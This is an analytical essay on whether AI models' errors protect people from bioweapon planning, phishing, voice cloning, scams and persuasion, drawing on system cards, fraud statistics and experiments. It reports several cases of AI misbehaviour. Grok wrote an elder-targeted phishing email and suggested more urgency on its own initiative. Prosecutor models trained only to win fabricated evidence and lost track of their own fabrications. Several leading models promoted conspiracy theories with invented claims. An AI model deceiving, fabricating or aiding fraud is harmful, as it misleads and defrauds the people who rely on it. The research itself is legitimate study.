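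Even with a flawless plan, someone would still have to produce the virus and turn it into a weapon. Anthropic emphasises that a large gap would remain between plan and execution, because this kind of work is difficult even for experts. The percentages in the table are therefore best used to compare levels of accuracy, not to estimate how likely an attack is.

### Errors as evidence that a model is safe enough

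Anthropic uses errors like these to help decide how dangerous a model is. Its lower threshold for biological and chemical risk covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons. Anthropic isn't certain that its recent models reach this level, but it treats them as if they do. A model reaches the higher threshold if a well-resourced team trying to make new, potentially catastrophic weapons could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists they would otherwise need.

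Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview didn't reach the higher threshold, partly because of its mistakes. The company asked over a dozen experts to explore what the model could contribute to a catastrophic weapon. Most found it a real time-saver, but one wrote that it suggested technical solutions "which would actually guarantee failure". Several thought the model helped most with subjects they knew least about, though one of them pointed out that this may be partly an illusion, because people are worse at noticing errors outside their own field.

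In September 2026 Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.1. It listed weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and technical calibration, and a tendency to make mistakes that take significant expertise to catch. Reviewers found quantities that were wrong by a factor of ten or more, and figures that turned out to be guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught more of its errors, while other users carried the errors into their plans.

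The kind of error has also changed. Mythos 5.1 almost never invents a citation, but it sometimes misrepresents what a real study found, and only someone who knows the field is likely to notice. An invented citation wastes a minute of a would-be attacker's time, but a misreported result could waste months. Each remaining error may therefore offer more protection against misuse than the ones developers have removed, and for the same reason do more damage to an honest researcher's work.

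One of Anthropic's exercises suggests that the need for expertise is shrinking. Five biologists with doctorates, each working with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two specialised in plant disease and three didn't. The specialists' plans scored slightly higher, but graders couldn't reliably tell which were which. The best non-specialist plan beat one specialist's plan on every measure. Specialists still noticed things that the model missed, such as a conflict between two forms of resistance. Seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

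That defensive exercise shows what the public would lose if models stayed bad at biology. Greater accuracy could help someone protect a harvest or attack one.

Anthropic's conclusion about Mythos 5.1 seems reasonable on the published evidence, but that evidence is thin and relies heavily on the opinions of a few people. Of three chemistry experts, two rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and the third gave it zero out of four. The experts also mostly used an earlier version without safety training, whose weaknesses may have been worse than the finished model's. Anthropic says this modestly lowers its confidence. The company describes outside testing of the model's ability to do AI research, but no similar outside check of Anthropic's overall judgement about biological and chemical weapons.

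The automated tests are inconclusive. In one, models had two hours to design and assess genetic sequences. Mythos 5.1 did better on every measure when it had more time and examples of earlier attempts, so the standard test may understate what the model can do. On difficult virology questions, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, while experts averaged 0.22. Mythos Preview had scored 0.57, yet plans written with its help contained an average of 4.3 critical failures, so a high score on such questions evidently doesn't mean that a model can write a plan that works.

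Anthropic didn't publish a new count of critical failures for Mythos 5.1. That count would help show whether the model is still on the flat part of the curve, where a few more or fewer failures hardly matter, or is nearing the steep part.

A model's errors are evidence of safety only when a team has no one able to catch them, and only until the model stops making them. Anthropic found that better prompts and software tools already reduce some of these weaknesses, though the gaps in ideas and knowledge persisted. Companies developing vaccines have good reason to want the remaining weaknesses fixed, which gives AI developers good reason to fix them. Anthropic also restricts access to the model's more sensitive biological abilities, rather than relying on errors alone.

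### Laboratories with fewer human hands

Researchers have begun to test how much of the laboratory work AI could do itself. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one such test, by Sequitur Research, which OpenAI included in its November document on GPT-6.2. The model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and check the results, all in simulation. The test can therefore measure mistakes in planning and in giving instructions, but not everything that goes wrong with real cells and equipment.

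*Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents turn a request in ordinary language into an experiment and run the instruments. People built the laboratory and still prepare its reagents and restock it, and they had to step in when equipment failed. The demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules, not living cells, and they don't show that a novice could do dangerous work.

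Turner worries that people need less practical skill to use such laboratories. In the earlier example, a novice had a 25% chance of getting a correct plan and a 25% chance of carrying it out. If machines raised the chance of carrying it out to 90%, the chance of success would rise from about 6% to about 23%, even if the plans got no better. Each improvement in the plans would then add more than three times as much risk as before.

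## Whether clumsy output protects the targets of fraud and impersonation

Unlike a laboratory plan, which fails if its content is wrong, a fraudulent message can fail just because it looks wrong. *Phishing* messages are made to look as if they come from someone trustworthy, so that the target will open a link, hand over a password or send money. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) notes that many such emails lacked coherent reasoning, a trustworthy presentation or correct grammar. Fake pictures and voices had flaws too, such as a hand with six fingers or a robotic tone.

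Clumsy output is disappearing as models improve. Most of the improvement that matters here is in fluency rather than accuracy, because a scam's central claim is false however well a model writes.

### What readers lose when the mistakes go

Suppose someone gets 1,000 emails that claim to come from banks, and 100 are fraudulent. Sixty of the fraudulent emails contain glaring mistakes, and so do 18 of the 900 genuine ones. If the reader deletes every email with a glaring mistake, 40 of the remaining 922 are fraudulent, or about 4%. Then the scammers start using a language model, and only two of their 100 emails contain glaring mistakes. If the reader deletes emails the same way, 98 of the remaining 980 are fraudulent, or 10%.

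The reader faces almost two and a half times as many frauds as before. Clean writing used to more than halve the chance that an email was fraudulent, but now it makes no difference. Readers who are still reassured by clean writing are worse off than those who never paid attention to spelling.

In *We set out to craft a phishing scam*, Reuters describes asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, for a phishing email aimed at elderly people. Grok wrote a warm appeal from a charity that didn't exist and, without being asked, suggested making the email more urgent. The writing wouldn't have revealed the scam, so recipients would have had to look up the charity.

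### Clicks on phishing emails

Heiding and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, tested how many people would click a link in a phishing email. They divided 101 participants into four groups. In the control group, which received arbitrary phishing emails, 12% clicked. The click rate was 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for emails from a tool that used AI to research each target and write the message without human help, and 56% when a person helped the AI.

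The automated emails therefore got 4.5 times as many clicks as the control emails. But they were personalised as well as better written, so the experiment can't show how many clicks scammers would lose if their emails contained spelling mistakes. Each group had only about 25 people, so the tie between AI and human experts is compatible with a true difference of 25 percentage points in either direction. The gap between the AI and control emails is too large to attribute to chance.

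A model's factual accuracy also matters in personalised phishing, or *spear phishing*. An email that congratulates someone on a promotion they never got is at least as suspicious as one with bad grammar. If an email mentions five personal details and the model gets each right 90% of the time, all five are right in 59% of emails. At 99% accuracy, all five are right in 95%. But a scammer can avoid most of this risk by mentioning a single detail, copied from the target's social media page. A model's fabrications therefore protect people less from spear phishing than from a long cyberattack, where the attacker can't skip the difficult steps.

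*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) tested emails that a model had written using public social media data. One group of people rated 35 of these emails, and another rated phishing emails from the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body that collects them. The AI-written emails got higher ratings for realism and lower ratings for suspiciousness. Among the AI-written emails, suspicion fell as personalisation rose, with a rank correlation of −0.49 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). Personalisation was weak in seven of the ten most suspicious emails and two of the ten least suspicious.

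The group that rated the AI-written emails knew slightly less about phishing, scoring 0.51 on average compared with 0.58 for the other group, which might explain a little of the difference. The ratings also don't measure how often people would click. Schneier on Security's *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams* points out that people tend to become more suspicious when asked whether a message looks suspicious. Nobody asks them that when a real phishing email arrives, so they are probably less wary of both kinds of email than these ratings suggest.

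### Why a scammer might prefer a bad email

Some scammers may have had a good reason to seem clumsy. In an advance-fee scam, a stranger promises the target a fortune and asks for a fee to release it. The best-known version, which involves riches from Nigeria, has long been a joke. In 2012, Cormac Herley of Microsoft asked in *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* why scammers kept mentioning Nigeria when most readers would laugh at it.

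Herley's answer is that sending a million emails is cheap, but somebody then has to persuade each person who replies. StatsChat's *Why Nigeria?* (2012) explains that this work is the scammer's largest cost, and that some people realise what is going on and drop out without paying. An absurd email puts off most of the people who would drop out later, which leaves the scammer with the most gullible.

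Suppose a scammer can send either a crude email or a polished one to the same million people. Each victim pays $2,000, and everyone who would pay after the crude email would also pay after the polished one.

| | Crude email | Polished email |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 100 | 2,000 |
| People who pay | 10 | 30 |
| Profit if each reply costs $100 to pursue | $10,000 | −$140,000 |
| Profit if each reply costs $1 to pursue | $19,900 | $58,000 |

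If each reply costs $100 to handle, the polished email finds three times as many victims as the crude one but loses money, because 1,970 of the people who reply never pay. If an AI handles the conversations for $1 each, the polished email earns almost three times as much as the crude one. The polished email becomes the more profitable choice once a reply costs less than about $21, because its extra 1,900 replies bring in an extra $40,000.

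The AI doesn't have to be good at persuasion either. If it got only half as many people to pay, the polished email would still earn $28,000, more than the $10,000 the crude email earned with human labour.

The switch creates 20 new victims, all of whom would have ignored the crude email. Manish Goregaokar similarly predicts in Complex Systems' *LLMs and the economics of Evil, Inc., with Manish Goregaokar* that people who felt too smart for the Nigerian scam should expect more sophisticated cons. Schneier and Raghavan (2023) add in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams* that one scammer could run hundreds or thousands of cons at once, in any language. Speakers of languages that few scammers could write may therefore lose more protection than English speakers.

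Herley also calculated that if potential victims become ten times rarer, the number a scammer finds can fall a thousandfold. When victims are rare, most replies are worthless, so the scammer has to filter more strictly, which also removes most of the people who would have paid. In the example, a scammer who spends $100 on each person who replies needs at least one in 20 of them to pay. If the scammer spends only $1 on each, one in 2,000 is enough. Cheap conversations can make it worthwhile to target groups in which hardly anyone would fall for the scam.

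This depends on whether Herley is right about why the emails are crude. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that he had no data on which emails succeed. Crude emails might come mostly from beginners who can't do better and rarely make money, while a few scammers with better stories do well.

The two explanations predict different effects from AI. If novice scammers write badly because they can't write better, a model that only corrects their prose should help them immediately. If Herley is right, better prose alone would hurt them, and Dark Reading has questioned whether generative AI helps these scammers at all. But once the AI also handles the replies cheaply, both explanations predict more victims.

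Herley's argument doesn't apply to an email with a link to a fake login page. The scammer does no extra work for each person who types in a password, and so gains nothing by putting people off. Mistakes in such an email therefore protect the target.

### Cloned voices and generated faces

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) found that listeners who compared an AI-generated voice with the real voice it imitated took the two for the same person about 80% of the time. Listeners correctly recognised a voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time.

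The 60% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often people mistook real voices for AI, because someone who called every voice fake would catch all the fakes. It also doesn't show what would happen on a real call. A parent knows their child's voice much better than a stranger's, but may not listen for flaws after hearing that the child is in trouble.

Other researchers had found that people judged AI-generated faces to be more human than photographs of real people. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) looked for the same effect in voices, testing both clones of particular people and generated voices that imitated nobody. The clones sounded realistic but not more human than real voices.

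Looking for signs of artificiality in a face can be worse than guessing. Someone who has to choose between a generated face and a real one, and rejects the one that looks less human, will tend to reject the real person. The old advice to look for strange teeth or mismatched earrings still works on bad fakes, but a face that passes this check may be more likely to be generated.

Software may do better than human listeners. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the British banking industry's trade body, calls voice-recognition software an effective defence in telephone banking. Losses from telephone banking fraud fell by 53% in 2025, to £7.9 million, the lowest on record, but some of the fall is because fewer people now bank by phone.

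### Chatbot text left in by mistake

A slip can also expose people who run networks of fake accounts. In 2023 the researchers Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer searched Twitter for the phrase "as an AI language model", which ChatGPT often used when it declined a request. The search led them to a network of 1,140 accounts that seemed to be posting AI-written text. In 2024 OpenAI reported that people behind covert political campaigns had also published its models' refusals by mistake.

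In a large network of accounts, even very rare slips matter, because one slip can lead investigators to the rest of the network. Suppose 1,140 accounts post ten messages each, and one message in 10,000 contains leftover chatbot text. The chance of at least one slip is 68%. If slips become ten times rarer, the chance drops to 11%.

That protection was always fragile, since an operator can search for the telltale phrase and remove posts containing refusals before publishing. Those posts appeared because operators failed to read the model's refusals, not because the model made errors. Investigators find only the networks that leave some detectable sign, so we can't tell from the known cases how many careful operators there are. Investigators can still look for accounts that post the same links or post at the same times, since better writing doesn't hide these patterns.

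### What the fraud figures can't separate

Reported losses have risen, but by less than one might expect if scams had become 4.5 times as effective. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) shows an increase of 26%, to $20.9 billion. Of about a million complaints, 22,364 involved AI, with losses of $893 million. Even if all of those losses were new in 2025, they would explain only about a fifth of the increase.

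The true share could be higher. According to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, the FBI's annual report first counted AI-assisted crime for 2025, and the bureau thinks the figures may be too low. In Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026), a survey of 5,173 US adults, victims said that 12% of scams involved AI or a *deepfake*, a realistic imitation of someone's face or voice. Gallup notes that victims may find AI hard to detect. Clumsy deepfakes are therefore more likely to appear in the statistics than perfect ones, and AI-related complaints could fall while AI fraud grew.

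Reporting habits can also change the totals. In Gallup's survey, victims had reported 13% of scams to federal law enforcement or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency. If that share rose to 16%, reports would increase by almost a quarter even if the amount of fraud stayed the same. Losses reported to the FTC rose from over $12 billion in 2024 to $15.9 billion in 2025. An FTC official quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* attributes part of the increase to a sharp rise in people reporting losses of $100,000 or more. Long AI-run conversations might have caused some of those losses, but so might many other things.

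The experiments and the official figures also measure different stages of a crime. Phishing and spoofing (faking a sender's identity) made up 19% of complaints to the FBI but only 1% of losses. Some stolen passwords lead to losses that the FBI counts under another category. Many clicks presumably lead to no loss, because the target gets suspicious on the next page or the bank stops the payment.

British figures are more revealing because they separate scams by the story the victim believed. UK Finance publishes losses from *authorised push payment* fraud, in which a scammer tricks someone into sending money. One category is CEO fraud, where the scammer poses as the head of the victim's company.

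| Kind of scam | Losses in 2021 | Losses in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonating police or bank staff | £137.3m | £55.5m |
| CEO fraud | £12.7m | £5.6m |
| Investment scams | £171.7m | £221.5m |
| Romance scams | £30.9m | £39.2m |
| All eight kinds, including four not shown | £583.2m | £576.4m |

Chatbots became fluent and widely available over these four years, yet total losses hardly changed. The comparison makes the trend look slightly better than it is, because 2021 was a peak during the pandemic, and losses have risen by 25% since 2023. But losses from police and bank impersonation, which polished writing ought to help, fell by 60% from 2021, and the number of cases fell by 80%. Losses from CEO fraud, which voice cloning ought to help especially, fell by more than half in 2025 alone, though there were only 197 cases that year, so a few large thefts could reverse the trend.

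Tennant's *UK fraud losses close to £1.3bn, reveals new report* attributes the growth of British fraud largely to AI, but UK Finance's tables don't record whether a scammer used it. The claims about AI in UK Finance's report come from a foreword by BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, two companies that sell fraud-detection technology. The recent rise has other explanations. Victims of investment and romance scams can take years to realise what has happened, so many of the cases recorded in 2025 began earlier. Since October 2024, banks have also had to refund most victims of these scams, which gives people more reason to report them.

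### Checking the payment instead of the prose

The fall in impersonation losses supports the view that people can manage without spelling mistakes to warn them. UK Finance attributes the fall to public campaigns and the warnings banks show during a payment. Banks also use *confirmation of payee*, which checks whether the name the customer types matches the name on the account. If a scammer poses as the customer's solicitor and supplies a new account number, the check can reveal the mismatch however well the scammer writes.

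Such checks have to be very effective to make up for better scams. If polished, personalised messages led 4.5 times as many people to try to send money, a check would have to stop 78% of those payments to keep the number of losses from rising.

Checking the name doesn't help when the victim knows whom they are paying and believes that person's story. This is usual in investment and romance scams, and UK Finance says such victims are likely to go ahead despite warnings. Romance scams involved 9.7 payments on average in 2025, often starting with small amounts that don't look unusual to a bank. The scammer also has to keep the story consistent throughout, so a model that contradicts messages it generated a month earlier would probably give the scam away, and a more reliable model would remove that warning sign too.

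Scammers also attack the checks themselves. They talk people into revealing the one-time passcodes that banks send to confirm card payments, and BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin report that criminals use deepfakes to pass the identity checks for opening an account. The passcodes still seem to help. UK Finance says they have reduced the average loss from card fraud, which fell from £410 per case in 2015 to £158 in 2025.

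AI can also detect fraud. In the experiment by Heiding and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, recognised well over 90% of phishing emails, including several that people had thought harmless, and raised few false alarms. A filter like this can identify what the sender wants the reader to do, so it doesn't have to rely on spelling mistakes.

Organisations can make such checks routine more easily than individuals can. One woman told Gallup that her father received an email on payday that seemed to come from an employee, asking him to change the account their wages were paid into. He was busy and did it immediately. A rule that someone must phone the employee first would probably have saved the money. Another woman, an accountant whose company has such a rule for large transfers, still lost her own money to a fraudulent advertisement on social media.

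British losses fit that pattern. In 2025, losses to authorised push payment fraud fell by 11% for businesses and other organisations, to £75.6 million, but rose by 26% for individuals, to £500.8 million. Romance scams target individuals, not businesses, which explains some of the difference. But businesses also have staff whose job includes phoning to check, while most individuals have only their own judgement of whether a message looks right.

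## Whether more accurate models are more persuasive

A scam depends on a lie, but someone who wants to change a vote or an opinion about vaccines may need only true statements. A more accurate model could therefore be more persuasive, because its claims hold up when people check them. It could be less persuasive when it argues for something false, because it runs out of true things to say. Or accuracy might hardly matter, because people don't check claims during a conversation.

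A simple formula shows when each of these would happen:

*claims believed = claims made × (1 − share false × share of false claims rejected)*

Suppose a model makes 20 claims and 30% of them are false. A listener who rejects 80% of the false ones believes about 15 claims. If only 5% were false, the same listener would believe about 19, so greater accuracy would make the model more persuasive. A listener who never rejects a false claim believes all 20 in both cases. But if the model is arguing for a false position, it may have no true claims to replace the six false ones. That would leave it with 14 claims, which is a weaker case even to a listener who believes all of them.

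The formula treats all claims as equally convincing. It also ignores the chance that a listener who catches one lie stops believing everything else.

### Why the number of claims matters

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with a language model that tried to change their minds. The experiments covered 19 models and 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation. A model with web search also checked 466,769 of the claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

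The researchers told the models to use one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to moral values. Presenting facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points when the model was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Training for persuasion made models as much as 51% more persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual never added more than a point.

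Most of what made persuaders more persuasive also raised *claim density*, the number of checkable factual claims they made in a conversation. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Claim density explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all experimental conditions.

A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI models with competitive debaters and people who persuade for a living. The 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for cash prizes. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than they did. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words.

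The researchers then limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed. It made about 12 claims per conversation, down from about 37, and did no better than debaters who had since been coached.

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive impact, while the number of *accurate* claims explained 75%. If listeners had been rejecting the false claims, the number of accurate claims should have predicted persuasion better. This gap isn't strong evidence by itself, because there were only 13 groups and the two counts tend to rise together. Listeners' reports are stronger evidence. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether listeners thought their partner had "lied or made things up". Listeners' sense of having learned a lot was also as strongly associated with false claims as with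 accurate ones.

Claim density doesn't fully explain persuasiveness, though. Coaching increased the number of claims debaters made by 54%, or about 1.6, which implies that they made four or five per conversation. The slowed-down AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive, so the debaters apparently persuaded more with each claim. Slowing the AI also changed the length of its messages and the wait between them, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the number of claims.

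### What persuasion training does to accuracy

In the 2025 experiments, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but the methods that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. The instruction to use evidence, which asked for high-quality facts, led a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to make more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. For GPT-4.5, that share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

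The table shows four other comparisons by Hackenburg and colleagues, in percentage points.

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the reply that a second model predicts will persuade most | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Training a model to imitate successful conversations | +0.3 (could be chance) | +4.9 |
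| Telling a model to use made-up information | −0.7 (could be chance) | −2.5 |

The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training. Such a system would move opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. It would make 22.1 claims per conversation instead of 5.6, and 29.7% of them would be inaccurate instead of 16.0%. Each conversation would therefore contain roughly three times as many accurate claims (about 16 instead of 5) and seven times as many inaccurate ones (between 6 and 7 instead of 1).

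The inaccurate claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. After controlling for the total number of claims, the researchers found no evidence that conditions with more inaccurate claims were more persuasive. They also point out that telling a model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive. But that instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the test can't show how a much larger increase would affect persuasion.

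If false claims are a by-product, they may appear because a model pushed to say more runs out of well-established facts and keeps making claims. A developer could then remove many of the false claims without making the model less persuasive.

Training can also increase fabrication much more than this. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, had small models play the prosecutor in cases from the Old Bailey, London's historic criminal court. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence. Another AI played the juror, and apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, training rewarded the prosecutor only for how far the juror moved towards conviction. When the juror started out sceptical, training the smaller prosecutor raised the juror's final probability of conviction from about 59% to 96%, and the number of fabricated claims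 from about one per case to more than six.

Here fabrication was associated with success, as were legitimate methods such as logical argument. The game's rules may explain the difference from the political experiments, because a prosecutor who has used up a fixed list of evidence can add new facts only by inventing them. The use of an AI juror may also explain it. The same model delivered the verdicts and counted the fabrications, so its blind spots could have affected both.

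The fabrications included both lies and hallucinations. As training went on, the prosecutors became worse at recognising their own fabrications, even when Wei and colleagues asked about them outside the trial. Teaching the models to detect fabrications didn't reliably make them argue more honestly, which suggests that a model that knows what is true may still depart from it when its training rewards only winning. The best results came from combining guidance on acceptable methods, a few honest examples and a penalty for dishonest tactics.

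### What accuracy does to persuasion

Researchers have studied how persuasion training affects accuracy much more than how accuracy training affects persuasion. In the political experiments, the closest thing to accuracy training was training models to imitate successful conversations, which happened to raise accuracy by 4.9 points and left persuasion about the same. Among models with the same training, larger ones were more accurate and more persuasive, but larger models are better at many things, so accuracy may not be why they were more persuasive.

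Political issues are also a poor test of whether the truth has an advantage, because there are usually true facts to support either side. Questions with a right answer are a better test. Jones and colleagues used an assistant that sometimes argued for wrong answers, and looked separately at conversations in which people couldn't use its past record to tell when it was doing so. When the assistant disagreed with someone in these conversations, it won them over 81% of the time if it was arguing for the right answer and 71% if it was arguing for the wrong one.

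Nearly all of that advantage came from people who were already confident in their answers. Arguing for the truth helped by about 1 percentage point with someone 50% confident in their original answer, and by about 17 with someone 90% confident. Confident people who were right kept their answers, while confidence made much less difference to people who were wrong. So arguing for the truth is an advantage mainly with people who already know it, whereas most people consult a chatbot about things they don't know.

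The assistant sometimes ran out of support for a false answer and gave up its position. This happened in 8% of the conversations in which it had to defend a wrong answer, and in only one of the 1,467 in which it defended a right one. Almost half of the conversations in which it gave up involved one puzzle, about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day for ten days. The assistant had to argue that the starter reached half its final size on day 5 instead of day 9, and it abandoned that claim 54% of the time. A newer model, GPT-5, never gave up in 702 conversations, though the researchers had by then dropped the sourdough puzzle and several others.

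Arguing for a wrong answer lowered the success rate of human persuaders more than that of GPT-5 in the same experiment. People succeeded 65% of the time with right answers and 33% with wrong ones, while GPT-5 succeeded 78% and 63% of the time. The difference between these drops could be due to chance. If it is real, language models reduce the disadvantage of arguing for something false.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

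The best evidence on false causes comes from four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked each person to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a model argue for or against it. Fact-checking classified 91% of these theories as false. The table shows how far belief moved on a 0-to-100 scale, and how often the model's claims were false when it argued for the theory.

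| Model | False claims when arguing for the theory | Change in belief, arguing for | Change in belief, arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 26.5% | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 22.8% | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only true claims | 5.9% | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7% | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Grok 4 | 82.1% | +20.9 | −18.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.6% | +16.1 | −25.3 |

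When GPT-4o was free to lie, it promoted conspiracy theories about as well as it debunked them. We would expect this from Jones and colleagues' results, since everyone in these experiments began unsure. People also thought the model made stronger arguments and gave them more new information when it promoted theories than when it debunked them.

Whether a model's claims are true does affect how persuasive it is when it argues for something false. Instructing the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments cut the effect of promotion by about two thirds and left debunking about as effective as before. The number of substantive claims barely changed, at 12 to 13 per conversation in all three GPT-4o experiments, so claim density can't account for the drop.

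The instruction reduced GPT-4o's persuasive effect in two ways. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, the model didn't, and often argued against the theory instead. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the rest, the model did argue for the theory, but with 64% of its usual effect. These figures imply that a little over half of the overall reduction came from weaker arguments and the rest from the model not promoting the theory. That split is approximate, because GPT-4o probably complied more often when more true facts supported the theory.

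The last three models in the table all had permission to invent evidence. Of these, Claude Opus 4.6 made the fewest false claims and raised belief the most. The three models differ in many other ways, but the comparison suggests that a more capable model needs fewer lies to promote a false theory.

Accuracy also made little difference to debunking. When arguing against a theory, standard GPT-4o made false claims less often than the version without safeguards (4.5% compared with 11.8%), but both reduced belief by about the same amount.

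These numbers allow a rough estimate of the net effect. If people used standard GPT-4o both to promote and to debunk conspiracy theories, average belief in the theories would rise if more than 52% of the conversations promoted them. With the instruction to be truthful, it would rise only if more than 71% did.

A propagandist would leave the instruction out, so any lasting protection has to come from the developer. GPT-5.2 shows that this is possible. It had the same permission to invent evidence as the other three models, but it argued for the theory in only 21% of the conversations in which it was supposed to, and 3.6% of its claims were false. Belief in the theory fell by 14 points on average. Claude, Grok and Gemini were leading models of the same period and complied 88% to 97% of the time, so greater capability doesn't automatically make a model comply less.

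### Misleading people with true statements

GPT-4o still raised belief in conspiracy theories by 4.6 points when instructed to stick to the truth. The few false claims that remained may explain some of this, but probably not all. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, promoting the theories raised belief by 10.7 and 11.5 points in the two experiments without the instruction, and by 5.1 points in the one with it. A model can mislead with true statements, which psychologists call *paltering*, by picking out suspicious facts, leaving out the context that explains them, or placing two facts side by side so that they seem connected.

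Measures of accuracy don't detect paltering, because they count how many statements are correct. A model could score 100% and still leave someone believing something false. After the experiments, a second conversation rebutted the false claims people had heard. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19 points, to below where it had started. Paltering is harder to correct, because a fact-checker has much less to rebut when every claim is true.

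Models that are allowed to lie rarely palter, which means misleading people with true statements. Only 1.4% of the conversations that Jones and colleagues analysed contained misleading statements but no false ones. If developers stop models from lying, persuaders who still want to mislead may turn to paltering, but the experiments with GPT-4o suggest that it would work less well than lying.

Accurate content could still do a lot of harm if enough people saw it. In *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) combined experiments on 18,725 people with crowdsourced ratings and machine learning to estimate how 13,206 items about vaccines affected people's willingness to get a COVID-19 vaccine. They found that unflagged content that encouraged doubts about vaccines had 46 times as much impact as the misinformation that fact-checkers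 had flagged. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* contrasts a false post about microchips in the vaccine with a factual article about a healthy young person who died after getting it.

According to MIT Sloan (2024), the unflagged content had more impact because far more people saw it, even though it was less persuasive per view. If a flagged falsehood were five times as persuasive per view, for example, the unflagged content would need 230 times as many views to have 46 times the impact. People wrote and published this material, so we can't tell from the study what AI would do. Flagging may also have kept some falsehoods from spreading further. Still, the result is a reason not to judge a persuader by its worst statements alone, because a lie that few people see can do less harm than a misleading truth that millions read.

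Chatbots already have that kind of reach, and they use many of the same techniques even when nobody has asked them to persuade. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated 6,000 conversations on everyday topics such as marketing and mental health, and found at least one persuasive technique in 7,654 of the 7,657 replies they examined. Logical argument appeared in 69% of the replies, compared with 23% of popular human answers to similar questions on Reddit. These figures are less alarming than they sound, because the researchers counted encouragement and compliments as persuasive techniques and didn't measure whether anyone changed their mind. Good answers also usually contain reasons and evidence.

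### When persuasion does good

Persuading someone of something true with accurate and representative evidence is hard to call a harm. In the GPT-4o experiments, a short debunking conversation reduced belief in a mostly false theory by 11 to 13 points. Debunking also produced large changes of mind more often than promoting the theory did. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by at least 40 points, versus 7% of those who heard the case for it.

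The effect on what people wanted to tell others was even larger. Participants in the fourth experiment wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. Debunking lowered the share who would post in favour of the theory by 24 percentage points and raised the share who would post against it by 22. Promotion by even the most effective model raised the share who would post in favour by only about 9 points, which could be due to chance. Nobody published their posts, but if people behave the same way online, false beliefs from a chatbot may spread less than corrections do.

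Debunking can work even before much evidence exists. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, ran one experiment within days of the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and another after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Among participants who believed a conspiracy theory about the event, talking to a model reduced that belief by about 7 points more than a conversation on an unrelated topic did, and by about 6 points more than reading a list of the known facts, so having true information available wasn't enough by itself. After the attack on Trump, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the model's responses contained less evidence and more advice not to jump to conclusions.

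The later effects were mixed. Two months after the first experiment, people who had talked to the debunking model were less likely to think the truth about a second attempt on Trump's life would stay hidden. The Kirk experiment showed no effect on beliefs about a church shooting a few weeks later, though general belief in conspiracies was about 3 points lower.

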